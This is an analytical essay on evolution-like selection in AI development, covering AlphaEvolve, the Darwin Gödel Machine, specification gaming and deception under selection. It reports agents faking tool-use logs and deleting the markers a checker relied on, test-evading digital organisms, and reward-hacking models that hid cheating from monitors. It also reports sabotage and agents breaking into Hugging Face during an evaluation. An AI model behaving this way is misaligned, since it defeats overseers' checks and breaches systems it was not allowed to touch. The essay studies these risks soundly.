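The makers could no longer predict how the oscillator would behave in conditions they had not tried, and nobody in the laboratory would have thought to list the soldering iron as one of them. This unpredictability is a nuisance in an oscillator, but it could be much worse in a system that acts in the world and has serious powers. The danger then comes from having those powers while being opaque, and a system trained without any evolution could be both powerful and opaque.

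### Judging a system by its behaviour

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has argued that today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to keep and copy. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They argue that as systems become more complex, people will inevitably evaluate them by their phenotype (what they do), and that this is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

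Even thousands of successful tests can leave rare failures undetected. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p = 0.0003 and n = 10,000. Passing 10,000 tests therefore excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A system just under that limit, used a million times a day, would fail almost 300 times a day. In general the limit is about 3/n, so excluding failure rates above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

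Hillis could avoid this problem because his networks did one narrow task and had only 65,536 cases to check. A language model is useful largely because it accepts any text, but that also makes it impossible to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Thompson hoped to make his circuits more robust by scoring each one on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He acknowledged that this might not work, because he could not test every combination of conditions. Thompson and Layzell warned that some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, perhaps permanently, which a short test would miss. The assumption also fails for programs that exploit their tests.

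But "inevitably" is too strong. Thompson and Layzell discovered that every pulse resets the entire tone circuit to a fixed, stable state. They concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, even though they did not know what stored the length of the pulse. Brief tests could not have established this. An evaluator may therefore be able to settle an important safety question while much of the system remains unexplained.

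Testers can also look for failures deliberately, as Hillis did with evolving test cases, and so find weaknesses that random tests would take far longer to reach. But a deliberate search that finds nothing gives no simple bound on the failure rate, because the 3/n rule applies only when the tests are a random sample of use.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that people will probably be able to judge AI systems only by their surface features, which he calls "not without risk". He and Simon Friederich had already conceded in *The Selfish Machine* that AI engineers may be returning to older traditions in which the underlying mechanism was partly or largely opaque. But he replies that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about genetics or embryology, and tools such as gene editing have only recently let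 anyone alter the genotype directly.

Boudry's example of dog breeding is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone leads to loss of control. Breeders knew nothing about genes but kept control of their dogs because they decided which ones mated. The example is less effective against the argument about rare failures. Inherited diseases that no breeder wanted have become common in many pedigree breeds, partly because breeders could not see which dogs carried them. A dangerous dog is also a single animal, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and a developer may run many copies at once.

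The argument about rare failures applies equally to a model that a company trains once by gradient descent and never breeds, so it does not depend on Darwinian selection. Selection would matter if the rare failure were the system copying itself outside its developers' control. One such event could leave many descendants, so a low failure rate would be much less reassuring.

Developers would depend less on behavioural tests if they could understand a model's internal workings. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible with methods much like those Thompson and Layzell used on the chip, such as switching off a component and seeing what changes. By 2026 researchers could explain some behaviours of large language models, but nobody could explain an entire model.

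*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. They reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is real progress on particular questions, but the method is still far from being able to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

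Developers can also try to train models that are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero. The resulting models performed simple tasks with compact mechanisms that the researchers could follow in detail. But they were less capable than ordinary models of the same size, much the same trade-off that Bird and Layzell had described for circuits.

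## Language models that rewrite and select AI programs

Evolving source code is one way to keep an evolved design readable, because programmers can inspect the code line by line. Koza's genetic programming did this, but it changed programs by swapping randomly chosen parts, and people had to write the mutation rules by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose the changes. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and an archive stores the promising ones as parents for later rounds.

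Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using a small language model trained on code, and needed millions of attempts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, with thousands of attempts. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

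### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a neural network to label images:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from the archive, together with other programs as inspiration. In the example the parent labels 86.2 per cent of the images correctly, and an earlier program 79.6 per cent.
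2. It puts the code and scores of both programs into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies that the network has only three blocks of layers. It proposes six, along with a training method that discourages large weights, and writes out the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements and runs the evaluator on the new program. Users can put cheap tests first, so that bad programs fail before they reach the expensive ones.
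5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores, and may become a parent itself.

An archive that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, and from "island" methods, which evolve separate populations side by side. The types can depend on features such as a program's length or complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

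Designing the evaluator is the hard part for the user. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing its results.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. Methods with fewer multiplications existed, but nobody could apply them recursively to larger matrices, where the saving matters.

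AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from an ordinary gradient-based program and improved its code through 15 mutations. The improved program then found the method, using gradient descent to adjust the numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some of the improvements are very small. The best known upper bound in one of Paul Erdős's problems fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. Anyone can check these results, but they are new records rather than new theories.

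The method has since spread. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that researchers used AlphaEvolve to show new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to problems such as the travelling salesman problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's software. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses.

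Google has used it on its own computers too. One evolved function helps to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The function gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. A job that would take half of each resource scores −3. A job that would take 90 per cent of the processing power and 10 per cent of the memory scores about −10, because it would leave memory that no other job could use. Google estimates that the function recovers 0.7 per cent of its computing resources worldwide. Its engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it and debug it.

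AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the language model it runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one, since halving the training time would take 69 successive improvements of that size.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the program that evolves is separate from the system that edits it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any interesting change, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

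The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be picked, but any agent in the archive can be. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. The system discards copies that can no longer edit code and archives the rest.

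Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems in existing Python projects, and in Polyglot it has to solve programming exercises in several languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
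| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The drop from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot is to be expected when agents are selected by their scores. A score based on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the best score among many agents probably owes something to luck as well as ability. The gain on the full benchmark is still large, but gains carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. On SWE-bench the improvement held up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but shrank from 30 points to 10 with o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, while the one evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 on SWE-bench. Some of the improvements were therefore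 general, and others probably suited only the model and tests used in the search.

All the improvement came from changes to the code around the language model, which stayed the same. The evolved agents could replace a particular piece of text in a file, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. Human programmers would recognise these ideas, and many of them were probably in the model's training data.

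Two comparison runs tested what the evolution contributed. In one, the first agent wrote all the modifications, so the agent making the changes never improved, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest version, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench. The archive helps because an agent that scores worse than its parent can still have better descendants. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

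A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The resulting agent was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues also rely on the assumption that agents that are better at coding tasks are better at improving themselves. That is plausible for a coding agent, since improving itself is a coding task, but it would not hold for an agent selected for writing poetry.

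### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The agents sometimes falsely reported using their tools. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that produced a fake log showing that it had run its tests and passed them all, when it had run none. The log then became part of the text that the model worked from, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed.

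Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this fault through evolution. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code recorded a marker. If markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points from a maximum score of 2. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents because cheating had been more common when the agents could see it.

After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the detection of fake tool use and tried removing it from the output. Another agent had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had done so by removing the markers the checker relied on, against explicit instructions. The model could still fake its tool use, but the checker could no longer detect it.

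A system that selected by score alone would have chosen the cheat. People caught it because they could read every change to the code in the archive. If the same trick had been spread across the weights of a neural network, reading them would not have helped much. Encouragingly, the same run also produced an honest solution, though nobody could have told from the scores which of the two was honest.

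### Successors, and evolution in the weights

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* lists 31 representative works from 2025 and 2026 on agents that improve themselves and on the code around them.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, from researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this system guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still be a good parent if its descendants perform well.

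The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next modification, or the rules for choosing parents, both of which people had written. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent change the procedure by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that produces new agents in one program that the agent can edit. Its designers wanted self-improvement to work outside coding, where being skilled at the task does not make an agent skilled at rewriting its own code.

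All these systems evolve code and leave the model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could one day rewrite the scripts that train their own models, but they did not attempt it because training is expensive. The evolution strategies that Qiu and colleagues tested, however, change a model's weights directly, though they discard every variant after scoring it. Population-based training, introduced in 2017, is closer to breeding. It trains several networks at once, replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, and varies the settings used to train the copies further.

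| System | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Who sets the fitness measure | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | A small language model | The user | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | A program | Gemini models | The user | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The parent agent | The researchers | The code, but not the model |
| Hyperagents | An agent's code, including the part that produces new agents | The parent agent | The researchers | The code, but not the model |
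| Population-based training | Weights and training settings | Training, and changes to the settings | The researchers | The settings, but not the weights |

### Evolution or design?

All five systems meet Lewontin's conditions. But when a language model reads a program, identifies a weakness and writes a fix, the process is much more like engineering than mutation. In the Price equation, the model's edits count as change during copying, and only the choice of parents counts as selection.

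Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaEvolve contributes. When they gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of the best programs found so far, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tried, so selection matters even with a good model. It also did worse when they used only a small model, on the one problem where they tried this, so the quality of the proposals matters too.

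These systems seem to be relying more on design and less on selection. FunSearch needed millions of proposals and AlphaEvolve thousands, although AlphaEvolve also gave its models much more information. Better proposals leave less for selection to discard, and a model that always proposed the right edit would need no archive. "Evolution" is a fair name for these systems today, but it may become less informative as the models improve.

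Either way, people control the selection. They write the evaluator, pay for the computing and decide which results to use, so this is a clear case of the breeder scenario. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has offspring only if the surrounding program selects it as a parent, and the agent cannot edit that program.

### Three kinds of evolution compared

Lo and Zhao ask how much faster evolution becomes when the variants are no longer blind. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment rewards one or the other. Those who choose correctly have m offspring and the rest have none. Suppose the first action succeeds with probability p, and a lineage chooses it with probability f. The lineage then multiplies by mf in some generations and by m(1 − f) in others, so its average logarithmic growth is

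ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is greatest when f = p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would do well for a while and then die out the first time that action failed.

Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by behaving differently:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, R is 0.081, or roughly 8 per cent of growth lost per generation. At f = 0.5, half as far from the best value, R is 0.020.

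In Lo and Zhao's example, the best f moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Growth regret then falls in the long run by about 15 per cent per generation under selection alone (Darwinian evolution), by 19 per cent when individuals also learn and pass on what they learned (Lamarckian evolution), and by 56 per cent when they also search among variants of themselves (agent-directed evolution).

The first two rates are close, so most of the difference between 145 generations with selection alone and 22 with learning arises because only one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour at the start. Individuals with a growth advantage of 0.081 need about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, generations to multiply 10,000-fold relative to the rest. An AI developer who finds one good program can avoid this delay by copying it to every machine at once. Selection would therefore be faster in a company's hands than the figure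 of 145 suggests, though that figure may be a better guide to systems spreading without anyone's help.

The ranking also holds only if, with these numbers, learning closes at least 7.8 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation. If it closed only 5 per cent, selection alone would be faster in the long run, because learning shrinks the differences that selection acts on.

In the model, testing more variants per generation always helps, but with diminishing returns. Testing ten instead of one shortens the process from 6.2 generations to 3.9. If each test uses resources, there is a best number of variants to test, and it is lower for hard problems, where even the best variant achieves little.

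The term "agent-directed" overstates the agent's role in the model. The agent decides how many variants to make, but an external evaluator picks the best. Every variant already moves in the direction the evaluator favours, whereas in the real systems finding that direction takes most of the effort.

If the evaluator has the wrong target, selection in the model can eventually correct the mistake, because individuals with the right behaviour still leave more offspring. But the correction is slow when the error is small. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the growth advantage is only 0.005, and a 10,000-fold relative increase takes about 1,800 generations. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine lack this safeguard. Their evaluators' scores determine which programs have offspring, so no separate test of success in the world can correct a bad score. A person has to notice the error, as Zhang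 and colleagues did with the missing markers.

### How much AI research AI systems do

Evolving programs is a small part of the work that AI systems now do on AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic measured this itself, and humans supervised the work. That month, Anthropic also reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

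The two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, since people must check what Claude does, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. Even when Claude leads a piece of work, a person may have decided that it should happen.

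The 26 per cent figure also does not measure Darwinian selection. A model that writes training code for its successor is mostly redesigning that successor, and Anthropic still decides whether to train it and whether to release it.

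## Variants that pass the test and defeat its purpose

A genetic algorithm chooses which programs to copy by their scores, and a score is only a proxy for what the designer wants. The algorithm copies high scorers regardless of how they got their scores, so selection improves quality only as long as quality is the best available way to score well.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 programs in a population do the intended task and pass eight of ten tests, while the remaining one does nothing useful but passes all ten through a loophole. If selection is proportional to the score, the useless program leaves 1.25 copies for every copy a working program leaves. Its descendants make up half the population after 31 generations.

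Lehman and colleagues point out that loopholes are also often easier to reach than real solutions. Repairing a program may take several changes that only work together, whereas a single deletion may fool a test. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to optimise it.

### Empty lists and somersaulting poles

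GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming, giving more offspring to programs that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected this program.

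In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code treated a missing file as a perfect match. The deletion was odd in evolutionary terms because it raised every other program's score too, so selection had not favoured it. This single accident disabled the test, and selection could no longer favour good programs over bad ones.

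Correcting the score can open a new loophole. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that each was a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

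Programs can also exploit patterns in a test that the experimenter never noticed. Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of the sensory information about the objects. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. The researchers solved the problem by putting the items in random order.

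### Ofria's experiment

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves inside a computer, become robust to harmful mutations when mutation rates are high. Organisms that performed certain logical tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Gains in replication speed would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to suppress them, but random inputs were not enough to do this.

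Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the rest. This should have stopped replication rates from rising, and for a while it did, but later they began to climb again.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They seemed not to replicate during the test, so the system kept them. Back in the population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

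He then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not doing it during the test. If it passed, it and its descendants could benefit from the task afterwards.

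Repeating the test would have solved only part of the problem. Ten independent tests would let through about one in 1,000 of the organisms that did a task half the time, but 60 per cent of those that did it one time in twenty, and those organisms would still gain a little speed.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This presumably worked because an organism could no longer avoid removal by passing one brief test.

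The organisms were short programs with no concept of a test, so they could not have hidden their abilities deliberately. Some mutations made organisms faster both in the test and outside it, and the test removed those organisms. Other mutations happened to make organisms stop on the test inputs and run faster on the rest, and those organisms passed. After enough repetitions, most of the remaining organisms behaved differently under test. This required only that the test differ from ordinary conditions in some way that could affect a program, and that mutation be able to produce a response to the difference.

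Lehman and colleagues collected these stories by writing to mailing lists, and chose their 32 from 90 submissions. The collection shows that the effect occurs, but not how often. Nobody counted the runs in which selection produced exactly what the researcher wanted, which could make the effect seem more common than it is. Loopholes that went unnoticed could not be submitted, which could make it seem rarer. Details can also change in the retelling. Ellefsen and Clune, who both contributed to the collection, had written in a 2015 magazine article that the organisms in Ofria's experiment gave wrong answers to the test questions, whereas in the collection they halted their replication.

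### Why imperfect control breeds resistance

Ofria's test was a control measure, but it selected for the organisms that could survive it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues argue that attempts to contain evolving AI systems would have the same effect. They expect that any control that is not completely effective "will select for the capability to circumvent the control", just as widespread use of antibiotics has spread resistance among bacteria.

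The process can be very fast. Suppose a measure removes 99 per cent of ordinary variants but only 50 per cent of a resistant one, which starts at one in a million. In each round, 1 per cent of the ordinary variants survive and 50 per cent of the resistant ones, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary grows fiftyfold. After n rounds the ratio is

10⁻⁶ × 50ⁿ

which is 6.25 when n = 4. If the population grows back between rounds, and both kinds regrow equally fast, it develops as follows.

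| Round | Resistant share before the round | Share of the population that the measure removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 11% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 86% | 57% |

The measure would seem to work as well as ever for three rounds, but by the fifth it would miss nearly half the population, so the people applying it would have almost no warning.

This result depends on three conditions:

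- The variants must differ in how well they survive the measure, and their copies must inherit the difference.
- The survivors must reproduce. If a million variants, one of them resistant, went through four rounds with no time to regrow, the chance that anything at all survived would be only about 7 per cent.
- There must be repeated rounds. After a single round, resistant variants are still only one in 20,000.

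The first condition shows that "unless it is completely effective" is slightly too strong. A measure that removed 90 per cent of variants regardless of type would be imperfect but would not select for anything. A measure selects only when some variants can survive it better than others, and then a more effective measure selects more strongly. If the measure in the example removed 90 per cent of ordinary variants instead of 99, resistant variants would take nine rounds rather than four to become the majority.

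Resistant variants must also come from somewhere, since exact copies of an escaped program would all be equally vulnerable.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the argument for AI systems that reproduce in the wild, and thinks they would probably be very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Malware and antivirus software have competed in this way for decades without a truly catastrophic result. That is reasonable evidence against sudden disaster, but people write most malware and have to devise its new techniques, so the comparison would be less reassuring for programs that could improve themselves.

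### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single model that leaves no offspring, so the resistance argument does not apply to it directly. But different ways of answering compete within the model, much as variants compete in a population. The problem with scores, which AI researchers call reward hacking, applies in full because training strengthens any trick that earns the reward.

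*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model being trained on programming tasks. The model sometimes got its code through the tests without solving the problem, and it often stated this plan openly in the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer showed the intention.

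A calculation shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose an answer scores one point if it passes the tests without a monitor catching it cheating, and zero otherwise. Honest attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time, so they score 0.4 on average. Open cheating scores 0.01 because the monitor catches 99 per cent of it. Disguised cheating scores 0.5 because the monitor catches only half of it, so training will favour disguised cheating.

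If the model instead loses a point when it is caught cheating, disguised cheating scores zero on average and honesty scores higher. So penalties can work, but only if the monitor catches disguised cheating often enough. If it caught just 5 per cent, disguised cheating would still average 0.9 with the penalty. Honesty would also score higher without any penalty if the model became good enough to succeed honestly 60 per cent of the time.

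Good behaviour can also be confined to situations that resemble the training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes a model at Anthropic that learned to hack rewards on programming tasks after researchers gave it information about such tricks. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

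The outcome resembles Ofria's first result, but the cause may be different. His test removed organisms that behaved the same way everywhere. Anthropic's safety training may simply have failed to carry over to agent tasks, without favouring different behaviour in the two settings.

An AI system that tries to find out how a test is scored can do harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

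Reinforcement learning in some ways favours such tricks more than Ofria's experiment did, because a capable model can produce elaborate strategies that random mutation would hardly ever reach. But developers can stop the training, correct the score and go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Deception with and without a reproductive stake

Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. In biology, he writes, deception means transmitting false information in a way that benefits one's own survival or reproduction. It does not have to be conscious. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings are deceptive, but the genes for them become more common because predators are fooled. A language model in use does not benefit in this way, because successfully misleading someone doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be.

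He explains the appearance of deception in language models as imitation. The models learn from text by people who lie, scheme and write stories about rogue machines, so they produce deceptive text where a human story would contain it, just as they declare undying love in a romance. He thinks a Darwinian case would require deceptive systems to out-compete honest ones over many generations, and the tendency to deceive would have to be heritable and pay off in the environment where selection took place.

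Such cases exist among very simple machines. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments by Sara Mitri and others with small wheeled robots that could switch on a blue light. The robots earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. Other robots lit up at the food but parked behind it, where rivals could not see the light. These robots meet Boudry's requirements, though no one would suppose they understood what they were doing.

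In their reply, Müller and colleagues put little weight on the distinction. They argue that deception gives a system leverage over humans whether it evolved or emerged from training, and that this leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They are right about the immediate harm, since a false report misleads its reader whatever produced it. But the distinction matters for predicting when deception will occur. Imitation should produce it where people would lie, while selection should produce it wherever it leads to more copies of the system.

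Imitation also seems unable to explain everything that happens in reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues' model had probably learned about cheating from human text, but the penalty made some behaviour less rewarding than other behaviour, and this changed how the model cheated. That is a feedback loop, even though it acts on ways of answering rather than on whole models with a stake in reproducing. Language models therefore fall between Boudry's two cases.

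Boudry replies that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and select against deception in later releases, so deception lowers a model's fitness. But companies can only select against the deception they detect, so retraining is an imperfect control measure and could favour deception that is harder to notice. Selection among released models is probably weak, though, because a company chooses among a handful of candidates a few times a year, whereas the resistant variant in the earlier example was one in a million. The greater risk is in training, where the score may apply to millions of answers.

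In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers how selection between whole systems might eventually favour deception. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each one's descendants receive. Fitness need not rise, because a system may design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself.

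Suppose human evaluators' ratings are the sum of a system's actual ability and its success at misleading them. A system with 6 points of ability and 3 of deception will receive more computing power than an honest one with 8 points of ability. A system with 8 points of ability and 3 of deception will do better than either, so selection favours ability and deception together. This is a mathematical result, not evidence about existing models. It also depends on deception raising a system's rating beyond what its ability earns, which would not be true if evaluators usually caught and punished it.

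Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. A system would then have no human evaluator to mislead, but the task might still not measure what people wanted. GenProg's sorting tests ran without human judgement, and the empty list still passed them.

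## Selection by breeders and selection in the wild

In most of the experiments described so far, a person wrote the score and controlled the software that did the copying. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a breeder scenario, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Success there means persisting and spreading, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains.

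In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich had already made a similar distinction, using biology's usual test of domestication, which is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. An animal that escapes and chooses its own mates is feral, and an AI system that copied itself without human supervision would be too. By this test, today's commercial models are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and leaving varied copies of itself.

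Boudry treats the two distinctions as equivalent. They coincide in the clear cases but not always, because a system that escapes human control of its copying need not evolve blindly. It might plan its own successors according to explicit criteria. Boudry and Friederich discuss this possibility and deny that it would be blind selection. It would not be a breeder scenario either, since no human would do the breeding.

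### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Under Lewontin's conditions, a population either evolves by natural selection or does not. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treated this as a matter of degree. He placed populations in an abstract space with a dimension for each feature that makes evolution more or less Darwinian. Paradigm cases have plenty of variation, accurate copying and small steps. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating.

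Boudry and Friederich use the dimensions below. The last column shows roughly where current AI development falls on each one, though they discuss this for only some of the rows.

| Dimension | What it measures | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of variation | How readily inherited differences arise | Abundant, from mutation and sex | Abundant, but mostly from developers |
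| Fidelity | How closely copies resemble originals | High but imperfect | Exact, unless somebody makes a change |
| Smoothness | Whether small changes have small effects on fitness | Fairly smooth | Unclear |
| Intrinsic features | Whether success depends on an individual's own traits rather than accident | Mostly | Partly; price and marketing also count |
| Reproductive specialisation | Whether a separate part, such as the germ cells, does the reproducing | High | Arguably high; developers copy the weights, not the running program |
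| Route of inheritance | Whether traits come only from parents | Parents only | Companies also borrow from rivals |
| Size of steps | How much changes at once | Small | Often large redesigns |
| Directedness | How far foresight guides variation and selection | Not at all | To a large extent |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important. They argue that the more foresight directs an evolutionary process, the less paradigmatically Darwinian the process is. Foresight can direct variation, as when an engineer uses aerodynamics to predict which change will improve an aircraft. It can also direct selection, as when people decide which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection has the greater effect, because a breeder who chooses among random mutations still decides which traits become common.

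The thesis is convincing as a description, but a less Darwinian process need not be slower or safer. Lo and Zhao's model showed how much directed variation can speed up adaptation. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection has less effect when improvements pass freely between lineages, but such transfers can also speed up adaptation. Open Forum points out that bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes that other lineages have already evolved, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation.

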